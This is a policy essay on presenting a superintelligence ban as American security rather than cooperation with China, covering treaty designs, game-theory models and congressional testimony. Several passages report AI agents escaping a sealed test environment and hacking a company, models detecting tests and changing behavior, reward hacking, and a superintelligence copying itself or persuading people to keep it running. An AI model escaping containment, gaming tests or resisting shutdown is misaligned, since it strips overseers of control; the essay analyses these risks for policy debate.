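# Presenting a Superintelligence Halt as American Security Rather Than Cooperation with China

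## What a halt would require and why China comes up first

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built one, but many of the leading AI companies say they intend to. Since 2025, a growing number of researchers, campaigners and legislators have asked governments to ban superintelligence. A lasting ban would have to bind China as well as the United States, which makes it sound in Washington like trusting a rival. In response, some advocates argue instead that a ban protects the United States from machines that no government, including the American one, could control.

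The best-known demand for a ban is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which dates from late 2025 and has 71,390 signatures by the organizers' count. The signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. They name no end date. A halt in this sense is a ban or open-ended stop on developing superintelligence that leaves other AI in use.

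The main fear behind calls for a halt is loss of control, when people can no longer correct, contain or shut down an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by an international group of scientists, uses the term only for cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, and adds that experts disagree widely about how likely such cases are. Other writers use it more loosely. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reproduces a three-degree scale from a 2025 review of definitions. "Deviation" does little harm and people can readily stop it. "Bounded" loss of control does serious harm that people can still interrupt. "Strict" loss of control, the kind advocates of a halt have in mind, does serious harm that people cannot easily interrupt.

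The argument moved into ordinary politics in 2026. In July OpenAI discovered that a swarm of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped a sealed test environment and hacked a private company. The Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* treats the episode as an omen, though it fell well short of strict loss of control. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned that such a swarm might seize the whole internet within six to twelve months, and he called for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI backed him. They asked the industry to "pace the frontier", which is much less than a halt. In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues,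 2026).

### What the ban would cover

A law against superintelligence alone would be hard to apply, because nobody knows beforehand which step will produce it. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives this uncertainty as its reason for also forbidding activities that "materially advance" toward superintelligence. The drafts therefore also cover precursors, meaning the chips, data centers, methods and existing models from which somebody could build superintelligence. The *UK ASI Draft Bill* from ControlAI, a campaign group, would ban superintelligence in Britain and "monitor and restrict" its precursors there. Precursors are difficult to restrict because they have many other uses. Barnett and Scher (2025) concede in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that it may be hard to tell a dangerous activity in a data center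 from a harmless one.

Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley whose staff have also written a detailed draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It measures training in floating-point operations, or FLOP, the elementary steps of arithmetic a computer performs while it trains a model. Anyone could train a model with fewer than 10²² FLOP. Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ would require approval and monitoring, and training above 10²⁴ would be banned. Owners of more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to house them in monitored facilities. Sixteen such chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. The draft also restricts research into methods that would get more capability out of the same chips, because such methods would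 soon make the FLOP limits largely ineffective.

These ceilings are lower than the word superintelligence suggests. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) estimates that by 2025 developers had already trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the limit. GPT-4 was the first of them. Under the agreement, people could go on using such models, and work on narrow applications such as medical diagnosis could continue. But no company could train a replacement on the same scale, and further training of an existing model would stop at 10²³ FLOP. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this would mean forgoing benefits, hurting industry and financial markets, and giving up the American technological lead. A halt under this design would leave other AI in use but freeze the part of the industry that attracts the most money and attention.

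### Why one country cannot do it alone

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States adopted such limits tomorrow and China did not, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. That company could then continue toward superintelligence, and if the result escaped control, the damage would spread beyond China. The United States would have given up its lead for a delay of about half a year. A pact between the two countries that nobody enforced elsewhere would also fail, but later, because the next closest developer would catch up, probably within a couple of years.

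The six months are a guess from late 2025, and the size of the lead is disputed. Trump claimed at the United Nations in September 2026 that the United States was ahead "by a lot", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. A longer lead would only postpone the problem, though it might still be worth having. Barnett and Scher suggest that the United States could halt first and use the time to negotiate, and that such a large sacrifice would convince other governments that it took the danger seriously. They do not expect the arrangement to last, because other nations would eventually build their own systems, which might prove uncontrollable and "threaten American sovereignty".

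China comes up before any other country because it and the United States host most frontier AI work. MIRI's draft agreement therefore begins with these two countries, with others to join later. They would be the only initial members of its governing council, which would act by unanimous consent. A training run in the monitored range, between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site. Even an accurate reading of the draft could alarm a legislator, because an American company could need a Chinese official's permission to train a fairly modest model in Virginia, even though Chinese companies would face the same requirement in reverse.

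Proponents of the race argument say that slowing American AI would give China a decisive advantage. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September, "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us." Trump has said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

Johnson and the MIRI researchers both think that an American halt would fail if China kept going. Johnson concludes that the United States must keep going too, while the researchers conclude that China must also stop. By itself, his sentence is an objection only to a moratorium that binds Americans alone. To count against a halt that binds both countries, it needs a further premise, either that China would cheat without detection or that the country in front could keep control of what it built and profit from it. The serious case for keeping the lead includes such premises.

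### One clause presented two ways

Framing means choosing which consideration to put first when presenting a policy whose content stays the same. An invented clause, much shorter than any real one, will show how this works:

> The United States and the People's Republic of China shall not develop superintelligence or permit anyone under their jurisdiction to develop it. Each may inspect the other's large data centers at short notice. Either may withdraw if the other breaks this undertaking.

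A speaker who prefers the cooperation framing might present a halt as a joint effort with China for the common good: "The two leading powers in AI face the same danger and have agreed to meet it together. They will open their data centers to each other, which will give the rest of the world the confidence it needs to join." A speaker who prefers the security framing would present the halt as a way to protect the United States from systems it could not control: "No laboratory in China may build a machine that could overpower this country. American inspectors will go in and check, and if Beijing cheats, we are free of the deal."

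Both speakers describe the clause truthfully, but the first doesn't mention cheating and the second doesn't mention that Chinese inspectors will visit Texas. An opponent can point out either omission in a sentence, so a framing that depends on nobody reading the text is unlikely to survive a committee hearing.

Altering the clause, by contrast, changes the policy. If a senator offered to support it on condition that American data centers were exempt from inspection, and its sponsors agreed, China would have little reason to sign the new version. The line between presenting a policy differently and changing it can blur over time, since people who accept an agreement because it promises inspections may later demand stricter ones. But the distinction is needed to judge whether the wording or the terms won a supporter over.

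In practice, advocates mix the two. MIRI appeals to common interest when it describes the race as a coordination problem in which nobody gains from a machine that goes rogue, but a few paragraphs later it calls superintelligence built anywhere a threat to every state's national security. Miotti's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) opens with the premise that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. ControlAI, which he founded and runs, recommended the essay to its readers as a case that countries need the same ban "to stay in control". Barnett and Scher list the best language for decision makers, and the terms to avoid, among the questions that still need research.

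### What counts as traction

Advocates naturally report every sign of interest, but some signs matter much more than others. Traction here means observable uptake by someone in office, in one of four forms, from weakest to strongest: holding a meeting, repeating the language in public, sponsoring a bill, and casting a vote or changing official policy.

A friendly meeting is weak evidence because the host risks almost nothing by holding it. Congressional offices receive people with opposite demands in the same week and are polite to most of them, and often the only account of what the host thought comes from the visitor. Repeating the argument in public is riskier, since opponents can quote it back. Sponsorship ties a member to a specific text, such as the ban on superintelligence that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed in September, which Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’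 ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) covered. Yet a member can sponsor a bill knowing that it will never reach the floor, and a bill's sponsors can change. Lau and colleagues relay a report that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was rewriting her FRONTIER Act and might proceed without Jay Obernolte, the Republican who had written it with her. A vote is strong evidence because members must choose on the record, with party leaders and donors watching, and because enough votes change the law. A change in agency policy is also strong evidence because people have to act differently right away.

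It also matters what lawmakers are supporting. In November, House members from both parties started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which more than two dozen have joined. Joining is a public commitment, so it is stronger evidence of support than a meeting. But the members want to curb AI's dangers without giving up American leadership, an aim that many firm opponents of a halt share. Even a vote for a halt would not by itself show that the security framing had persuaded anyone, because members might vote for it out of worry about jobs or dislike of the AI companies.

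### The administration's "super intelligence"

The term "superintelligence" can now mislead in official US documents. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an executive order that requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". He said the word "artificial" made the technology "sound fake". The full text, printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, applies the new term to whatever federal law already defines as artificial intelligence. The order gave the president's science adviser until November 28 to propose a new statutory definition, but the existing one applies until the president or Congress replaces it.

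The administration therefore uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, not specifically systems that surpass human beings. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that the White House used the term for America.gov, a portal that answers questions about government services and is to handle passport renewals. In October, Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reported the creation of a group that also has the term in its name, led by Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In November, the State Department referred to "the SI era" when it announced a ten-country pact on supply chains and infrastructure. Tseng, writing for The Epoch Times, noticed a footnote explaining that some of the signers call SI artificial intelligence.

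Whether "superintelligence" is spelled as one word or two doesn't reliably show which meaning is intended, especially in reports of speeches. On September 23 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "a globalist scheme of control for superintelligence", which MeriTalk printed as one word. Kratsios was talking about global governance of AI as a whole, though a reader who knew only the older meaning would take his remark as a considered refusal of a treaty like MIRI's. His rejection would surely cover such a treaty too, which is bad news for anyone who wants one, but it does not show what he thinks about a ban on only the kind of system that advocates fear.

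The new usage also makes the advocates' demand easier to misunderstand. LawAI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* points out that the terms people choose for a technology support different regulatory analogies and affect how they write laws for it. An official who has spent the autumn replacing "AI" with "super intelligence" in agency documents may well take "ban superintelligence" as a proposal to ban all AI, from weapons software to the passport website.

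## The argument that superintelligence threatens the government that builds it

Advocates who defend a halt on grounds of national security start with what a superintelligence could do to the country that built it. China comes in afterwards. Reduced to its premises, the argument runs as follows:

1. Nobody can control a superintelligence with present methods.
2. An uncontrolled superintelligence would endanger the state that hosts it, whoever built it.
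3. The country that builds one first therefore wins nothing.
4. A country that stops building is therefore defending itself, whatever it thinks of its rivals.

The last line leaves open whether the United States stops alone or together with its rivals. The difference matters because an American who accepts every premise may still fear that a superintelligence built in China would endanger the United States too.

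### Versions of the argument

ControlAI puts the argument most bluntly. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour warn American readers that developers of superintelligence are creating an "enemy from within". They write that AI systems might seize power from the federal government on their own, or might enable the companies that build them to seize it. Leahy and Alfour also quote the head of an AI company who ranks AI companies as the next tier of risk.

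The danger of a corporate coup and the danger of losing control of a superintelligence depend on different facts. Someone would still control the superintelligence after a coup, so a person who expects one has not accepted that control is impossible. That person could also reasonably prefer a remedy other than a halt, such as a public takeover of the laboratories.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) grant the assumptions of people who want to race to superintelligence and argue that a race looks disastrous even so. Those people assume that superintelligence would give its first developer a military advantage decisive enough to undermine even a rival's nuclear deterrent. They also assume that governments are well informed, rational and concerned above all with survival. But a machine that could defeat the Chinese armed forces could presumably defeat the American ones too,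 so losing control of it would threaten the United States at least as gravely as losing the race. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, and their argument does not require proving that it will happen.

Katzke and Futerman add that a decisive advantage would probably have to arrive suddenly. If AI improved gradually, rivals would notice the danger in time to copy the methods or attack the project. But a sudden leap, perhaps through AI systems that design their own successors, would leave engineers very little time to adapt their methods of control, so the superintelligence most likely to give a decisive advantage would also be the most likely to escape.

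The two later made this argument to policy readers in AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025). The article opens with the atomic bomb and the arms race that followed. It closes by urging Trump to oppose the building of superintelligence "at home and abroad", firmly enough that China would have to negotiate. It then appeals to the interest both countries share in avoiding a race. The article therefore uses American security to argue for a remedy that the United States and China would carry out together.

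Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute makes a version of the argument that doesn't depend on a coup. In his newsletter *Import AI 435*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) summarizes Aguirre's paper "Control Inversion" as arguing that a tool gives power to its user, but AI will increasingly "absorb power" as it becomes more general and autonomous. People who survived the transition would find that they had unintentionally disarmed themselves. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how control could become difficult even while the off switch still worked, because once AI runs through a country's infrastructure and institutions, switching it off takes coordinated action and independent alternatives. A government in that position would keep its formal sovereignty but have little practical control. This version is easier to believe than a machine uprising, but it is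 less frightening, and it seems to call for backup systems at least as much as for a ban.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) is the newest academic version of the argument. International relations scholars call the world of states anarchic because no authority stands above them. A state with superintelligence might become that authority, turning anarchy into hierarchy. But if the superintelligence escaped, according to the paper, "it might itself become the hierarch." The paper presents this as a third danger of racing, alongside the familiar dangers of losing the race and starting a war.

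### Whether superintelligence is near

A legislator might accept all of this and still ask whether superintelligence is coming soon. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (February 2026) was skeptical. Developers had long improved their models by scaling, which means making them larger and using more data and computing power. According to the commentary, scaling "seems to have hit a wall", with modest gains on selected benchmarks and no dramatic breakthroughs. The leading models had become so alike that industry analysts called them commodities. The commentary used this to defend Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China.

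It has turned out to be a poor description of 2026. Anthropic soon announced Claude Mythos, which Leahy and Alfour describe as already superhuman at finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. The company did not release it to the public because of those abilities. ControlAI has an interest in making AI sound dangerous, but OpenAI's runaway agents demonstrated similar skills in July. Rendall and colleagues note that coding agents now play a crucial role in AI engineering, and suggest that this may be an early stage of AI speeding up its own development.

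None of these systems is a superintelligence. A program can be better than any human at breaking into computers and still be much worse than people at many other tasks. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 experts gave even odds that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Rendall and colleagues report that estimated timelines have shortened quickly since then, and that many experts now expect artificial general intelligence, which would match the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks, within a decade. Superintelligence might follow soon after or take much longer. Skeptics reply that good ideas still have to pass through procurement and production, which would slow any economic explosion. That is a sensible point about growth, but it is less reassuring to a government worried about a system that can do its damage over the internet. The events of 2026 showed that progress had not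 stalled, but the date of superintelligence remains uncertain.

People who think superintelligence is close have more reason to stop everyone from building it, but also more reason to build it first, so a short timeline does not by itself favor a halt. Brookings cites an article in which Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman argue that if superintelligence is achievable, the United States should keep China behind by tightening its chip controls "to the limits of enforceability". A long timeline weakens the case for a halt, at least for one that restricts precursors, because strict ceilings on training would burden the country from the first day, while the danger might not arise for decades.

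### Whether control could keep pace

Rendall and colleagues explain why engineers cannot simply tell an AI system what to do. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the system earns rewards that stand in for what people want. Capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. Even when a system does what its trainers want, they mostly don't know why, since many different goals would produce the same behavior in training but different behavior later. Tests are a poor check because frontier systems can frequently tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behavior in response. Rendall and colleagues cite OpenAI's own documentation for its GPT-6 Astra model on this point, and the investigations into the July hack as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward.

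This is good evidence that present methods do not reliably control present systems. Applying it to superintelligence, as the premise does, is an extrapolation, but a reasonable one, because deception and escape should become easier as systems grow more capable. Rendall and colleagues compare a person hoping to restrain a hostile superintelligence to a small child hoping to control an adult. The superintelligence could copy itself across the internet or persuade somebody to leave it running. But the comparison assumes that it would try to resist, which is disputed. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either way about whether AI systems that seek power pose a large risk to human survival. In the 2023 survey, a minority of the researchers, forty percent, thought power-seeking AI was at least as likely as not to emerge by 2043.

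Optimists can also object to the word "present". Nobody proposes to control a superintelligence with the methods of 2026, and those methods may improve along with the systems. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a well-known version of this case in 2024. He argued that with a healthy lead, the United States could "cash in" some of it at the dangerous moment to do extra work on safety, but that with a narrow lead or none, it could not.

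Rendall and colleagues answer that the plan depends on other people behaving well. China would have to refrain from attacking while the United States pulled ahead, and Washington would have to use its lead to work on safety. They doubt that the Trump administration would do so, since it has announced that it wants global dominance in AI and has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would share human aims. This is a fair criticism of the present government but a weaker objection to the plan itself, because a later president might care more. A more general difficulty is that a lead only helps if the country in front is willing to give some of it up, and that country raced because it feared losing its lead.

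Advocates can defend the more modest premise that nobody has shown that the methods of control will be ready in time. This premise is also closer to the *Statement on Superintelligence*, whose signatories allow that scientists may one day find development safe. But it does not support the claim that a builder is certain to gain nothing. If control might succeed, being first might bring an advantage, so the argument depends on how likely control is to succeed.

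### A builder who keeps control

If the United States builds a superintelligence and it obeys, America and its allies might gain a lasting version of the supremacy they enjoyed after the Soviet collapse. Dario Amodei, who asked for a slowdown this September, called this an "eternal 1991" in 2024. Anyone who considers this outcome likely would see a halt as giving up the victory that comes from being first.

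Katzke and Futerman answer that a state would have to avoid two dangers besides loss of control. One is that China might attack American data centers before the machine is finished, if its leaders believed the machine would leave them unable to defend themselves. Secrecy might help, but the project would be hard to hide because it would need enormous amounts of power and equipment, and even the Manhattan Project leaked. Stopping Chinese spies from stealing the results would preserve the American lead, but it would also give China a stronger motive to attack.

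The other danger arises if the project succeeds. A company, an agency or a project leader would operate the superintelligence, rather than the country as a whole, and whoever held a machine stronger than any foreign army would also hold one stronger than Congress, the courts and the police. Katzke and Futerman recall that the founders designed American institutions to prevent such a concentration of power. A race would make the danger worse, because a crash program has to move fast and in secret. This adds to the argument about sovereignty, since it would worry even someone who expects the engineers to succeed. It establishes only a risk of tyranny. Presidents have commanded nuclear weapons for eighty years without becoming dictators, although those weapons are of little use for governing a country and need human operators who can refuse an order.

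The weak point in Katzke and Futerman's case is that its conclusions follow only for the few people who think superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. They say the dominant view in American politics is instead that the country should keep a general technological lead over China, which need not include a race to superintelligence. Speaker Johnson could accept every step of *The Manhattan Trap* and still oppose a moratorium, as long as he believed he was defending ordinary AI. Some experts also deny that the military advantage would be decisive. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against a superintelligence. If he is right, a country would gain less by building superintelligence first and have less to fear if a rival did.

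Katzke and Futerman also describe a case that is awkward for their own side. Suppose the United States is about to build a superintelligence and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it will escape and threaten human survival. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one, with results that American leaders consider just as bad. A government that cares only about its own survival would build the machine, because 10 percent is less than 20, even if its leaders believed everything the advocates told them about the danger.

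### A formal model of the choice

People who make the race argument often treat the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. The essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* uses the usual definition, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A promise to halt would then be worthless, because each side would gain by breaking it. Katzke and Futerman think the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does and races only if it expects the other to race. In their illustration, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race.

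Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when self-interest alone would lead a country to pause. In their model, two states each choose once whether to race or pause. A state that races moves faster than one that pauses, but if it wins, there is a 15 percent chance that its superintelligence escapes control. There is no such risk if a pausing state wins. If the winner keeps control, it receives 1 and the loser receives 1 − *W*, where *W* is the size of the winner's advantage. When *W* is 1, the winner takes everything. If control fails, both states lose *C*, which may be much larger than 1.

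The model also needs a rule for who wins. If both states make the same choice, the one in front wins with a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is its lead in capability and σ measures how uncertain the technology is. Equal rivals each have a chance of one half. Racing against a rival who pauses improves the odds by an amount that depends on *B* = (1 − *s*) ÷ σ, where *s* is the racer's safety level, here 0.85. Writing *L* for a state's chance of losing when both make the same choice, Roussel and colleagues derive two thresholds. A state will pause if its rival pauses when

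*C* ≥ [*W* ÷ (1 − *s*)] × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × *L* − 1

and will pause even if its rival races when

*C* ≥ [*sW* ÷ (1 − *s*)] × (e^*B* − 1) × *L* − 1.

For equal rivals in a winner-takes-all contest, with σ at 0.1, the thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. If the harm from an escape is less than 1.6 times the value of a safe victory, both states race. If it is more than 8.9 times that value, each pauses regardless of the other. In between, each pauses only if it trusts the other to do the same. This wide middle range is the trust dilemma. Both thresholds fall when winning matters less, to about 0.8 and 5.9 with *W* at 0.7. Greater uncertainty about the technology also lowers them, because neither side can be sure that racing would succeed.

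A large lead produces a different outcome, which Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. Suppose the United States would win nine times out of ten if both countries behaved alike. It would then pause on its own once the harm from an escape reached about 1, but China would keep racing until the harm reached about 3.7, because skimping on safety would be its only hope of catching up. In this model, American superiority makes the United States more willing to pause and China less willing.

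Roussel and colleagues list several simplifications in their game. It has one move and two players, and they expect that more players would leave less room for a pause. It ends when somebody builds a superintelligence, although in reality the loser might build another. It treats a country as one rational person, but American presidents face an election every four years. Root (2026) works through a series of such games in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study, and likewise finds that adding existential and systemic risks could create conditions for cooperation.

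A more important limit here is that, in the model, someone still wins when both states pause, and wins safely. The "moratorium" is therefore a slower, perfectly careful race, whereas in an open-ended halt nobody builds superintelligence. A leading country gives up much more under a halt, so the thresholds do not carry over directly. In the model, enough caution also removes all the danger, an assumption that the optimists accept and advocates of a halt reject.

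Roussel and colleagues also argue that a pause is becoming more plausible because governments increasingly fear loss of control. Much of their evidence about governments, such as Biden's executive order on AI safety and the early safety summits, dates from 2023 and 2024, before Trump returned to office. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors, one of them Aguirre, are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which wants a ban. The mathematics, which does not depend on any of this, shows that a state can have selfish reasons to pause, but it does not show that the United States or China has them now.

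### A worked example with invented numbers

A simpler calculation, using invented numbers, can model a true halt. Let a safe American victory be worth +10 to the United States, a safe Chinese victory −10, loss of control −100 whoever built the system, and no superintelligence 0. If both countries race, somebody builds a superintelligence, and the chance that the United States builds it first is 0.7. If the United States stops alone, the chance that China builds one anyway is 0.9. Let *p* be the chance that a superintelligence escapes control once built.

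Racing then has an expected value of (1 − *p*) × (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10) − 100*p*, which simplifies to 4 − 104*p*. Stopping alone is worth 0.9 × [−10 × (1 − *p*) − 100*p*], or −9 − 81*p*. A halt that both sides keep is worth 0.

| Chance of escape (*p*) | Racing | Stopping alone | Mutual halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.9 | −10.6 | 0 |
| 15% | −11.6 | −21.2 | 0 |
| 30% | −27.2 | −33.3 | 0 |
| 60% | −58.4 | −57.6 | 0 |

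A mutual halt beats racing once *p* exceeds about 4 percent, while stopping alone beats racing only above about 57 percent. Between those figures, an American president who cared only about security would sign a halt that bound China but would keep racing without one. That range includes the 15 percent that Roussel and colleagues assume, as well as the estimates of many people who consider themselves seriously worried about AI. For them, the security argument supports a halt only if it binds China, so it cannot replace an agreement with Beijing, even when the speaker barely mentions one.

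At the low end, the halt would also be hard to keep. If China stopped and the United States secretly went on, the United States would be sure to build superintelligence first, and its expected value would be 10 − 110*p*, which is positive until *p* reaches about 9 percent. So between 4 and 9 percent the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which both gain from a halt but each is tempted to cheat. Above 9 percent neither has a reason to cheat unless it suspects the other, which is the situation that Katzke and Futerman describe. A mutual halt can be better than racing even with a moderate risk of cheating. If there were a 10 percent chance that China would build a superintelligence despite the agreement, the halt would still be better once *p* passed about 5 percent. How well the United States could detect cheating depends on verification, the means by which each side checks compliance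 for itself.

The example also helps explain ControlAI's position. Leahy and Alfour say that it is good for a country to ban superintelligence on its own, but they would restrict the precursors only through a conditional agreement, whose limits bind a country once its main rivals are bound too. They regard superintelligence as uncontrollable, which puts *p* close to 100 percent. At that level, racing is worth −100 and stopping alone is worth −90. Stopping alone is better by only 10 points, which come from the one-in-ten chance that China doesn't build superintelligence either.

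Some readers will find −10 far too mild a figure for a Chinese victory. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might reason, as the Cold War slogan had it, "Better dead than Red". Katzke and Futerman's own example also treats subjection to a rival as equal to extinction. If a Chinese victory also counts as −100, racing is worth −23 − 77*p* and stopping alone is worth −90. Stopping alone then makes sense only if *p* is above 87 percent. But a mutual halt beats racing even when *p* is zero, because a 30 percent chance of losing is intolerable in itself. Fear of China is therefore a strong argument against a halt that binds only Americans and for one that binds both countries. This helps the advocates only if a mutual halt is available.

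The result depends most on the 0.9 chance that China builds a superintelligence if the United States stops alone. If that chance is 0.5 and the other values stay as they were at first, stopping alone beats racing once *p* exceeds about 15 percent instead of 57. At 0.3, the threshold is about 9 percent. If China is certain to build one, stopping alone never beats racing. Two people can therefore agree exactly about the danger of the technology and still disagree about a unilateral halt because they judge China's intentions differently.

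The evidence on those intentions is mixed. Rendall and colleagues say that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and they quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who holds that people with American ties constructed almost all of the story that it is. But Roussel and colleagues cite the American Enterprise Institute's reply to the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which pointed out that the head of Alibaba, the Chinese internet company, had announced a roadmap toward superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment. That is a company's roadmap, not a national program, but a country that is not racing today could still build a superintelligence in ten years if its rival had stopped working on one. The number should also cover every other country that might build one, which pushes it back up.

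## Competing with China while banning one kind of system

Most China hawks want to defend an American lead in AI as a whole, and they can keep that aim while agreeing that racing to superintelligence is a mistake. Some advocates therefore tell hawks that the United States can keep competing with China in business, science and weapons, and give up only the one kind of system that nobody could control, even the country that built it first. The offer is good only if superintelligence can be stopped without stopping much of that other competition.

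### Mark Beall's two races

Mark Beall put a version of this position to Congress on June 25, 2025. In the official transcript, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), the chairman introduces him as president of government affairs at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, and says he helped launch the Defense Department's Joint AI Center. Thunderbird School of Global Management's *Mark Beall*, a faculty biography, describes him as the first director of the center's strategy and policy directorate. ACT-IAC's *Mark Beall*, a biography from his Pentagon years, says he was previously a special assistant to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and worked there on great-power competition, which includes rivalry with China.

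Beall told the committee that the United States was in two races with China. The first is for commercial dominance, although his description also includes military and geopolitical advantage. He called it the ancient game of great-power politics with new pieces. The second is toward superintelligence, and he described it as humanity against time, because people might lose control of such a system. He said that if any nation built one today, the result could be a crisis, particularly if the nation was hostile.

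He summed up his program as "protect, promote, and prepare". Under "protect", he wanted to keep American technology out of Chinese hands, and he cited an estimate that smugglers had moved about 100,000 advanced AI chips, worth some $2 billion, into China in a year. Under questioning, he backed a bill to stop Chinese users from renting restricted chips through cloud services. He also asked Congress to consider when a model becomes too dangerous to release for public download. Under "promote", he called for "deregulation and acceleration", the spread of American AI systems abroad before allies had to choose an unfriendly alternative, and a military "twice as lethal at half the cost".

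Superintelligence came under the third. Beall urged Congress to set up a classified program to test AI systems for loss of control and for use as weapons. If very powerful and uncontrollable systems appeared imminent, he said, the United States would have to consider narrow talks with China on reducing the risk. He said Washington should tell Beijing that America would outcompete it, but that "there could be room for a discussion" of guardrails on superintelligence with suitable verification.

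This is much weaker than a halt. A discussion of guardrails might lead to one, or it might lead to shared safety standards under which both countries kept building. Beall's warning about such systems "in the wrong hands and without guardrails" could also suggest the opposite conclusion, that they would be safe in American hands with guardrails. One committee member went on to call for the urgency of a new Manhattan Project. Advocates who use the two-race argument for a halt have to add the premise that nobody can win the second race.

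When asked how countries might agree on limits, Beall named two areas besides superintelligence in which the United States needed to know what it wanted. One was lethal autonomous weapons. The other was strategic stability, which AI might upset by inventing new missiles or missile defenses. Both belong to the military part of his first race, so superintelligence was not his only exception to open competition.

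Beall's condition for talking to China may leave too little time for inspections. Inspectors need time to prepare, and governments that wait until uncontrollable systems look imminent may have none left. Beall himself told the committee, when speaking of strategic stability, that governments act either too early or too late when something changes exponentially.

Kelly, Beall and Elmgren travelled to Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026, as private researchers, to discuss loss of control with Chinese officials and experts. In *Ahead of Beijing* (2026), they told American readers that common cause on such risks "is not a concession" but a strategic choice. In China, Beall drew on Western and Confucian philosophy to argue for restraint and stewardship. He had given Congress a security framing and gave his Chinese hosts something closer to a cooperation framing. The two are compatible, but a hostile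 senator could exploit the contrast.

### ControlAI's line between superintelligence and its precursors

ControlAI took the same position in April 2026, but it started out wanting a ban and had to show that one would not weaken the United States. Leahy and Alfour were responding in part to proposals to forbid new data centers in the United States, which they called "unilateral disarmament". But they would ban superintelligence in America whatever China did.

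Leahy and Alfour treat precursors differently because these systems already supply military and economic power. Armies have used them in Ukraine and in the conflict between the United States and Iran. Biologists depend on AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and programmers use AI for most software tasks. A country that gave up precursors on its own would be hoping its rivals followed, and Leahy and Alfour see no reason to expect China to do so.

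They also think a data center ban would not reliably prevent superintelligence. Companies that could not build data centers would spend the money on better algorithms, which might eventually produce a superintelligence in the data centers that already exist. They illustrate this with an estimate by Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI, that training GPT-2, an early language model, may have cost about $43,000, while training an equivalent now costs about $73. Companies could also build data centers abroad.

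Beall and ControlAI agree on protecting American technology. Leahy and Alfour complain that AI companies publish key methods and let the public, including adversaries, use their best systems, and they point out that nobody would let Lockheed Martin do this with the F-35. But they strongly oppose the deregulation and acceleration that Beall recommends, because unregulated companies would go on to build superintelligence. For ControlAI, competing with China means keeping the strength America already has and guarding it better, so a hawk who wants to move faster would get less from ControlAI than from Beall.

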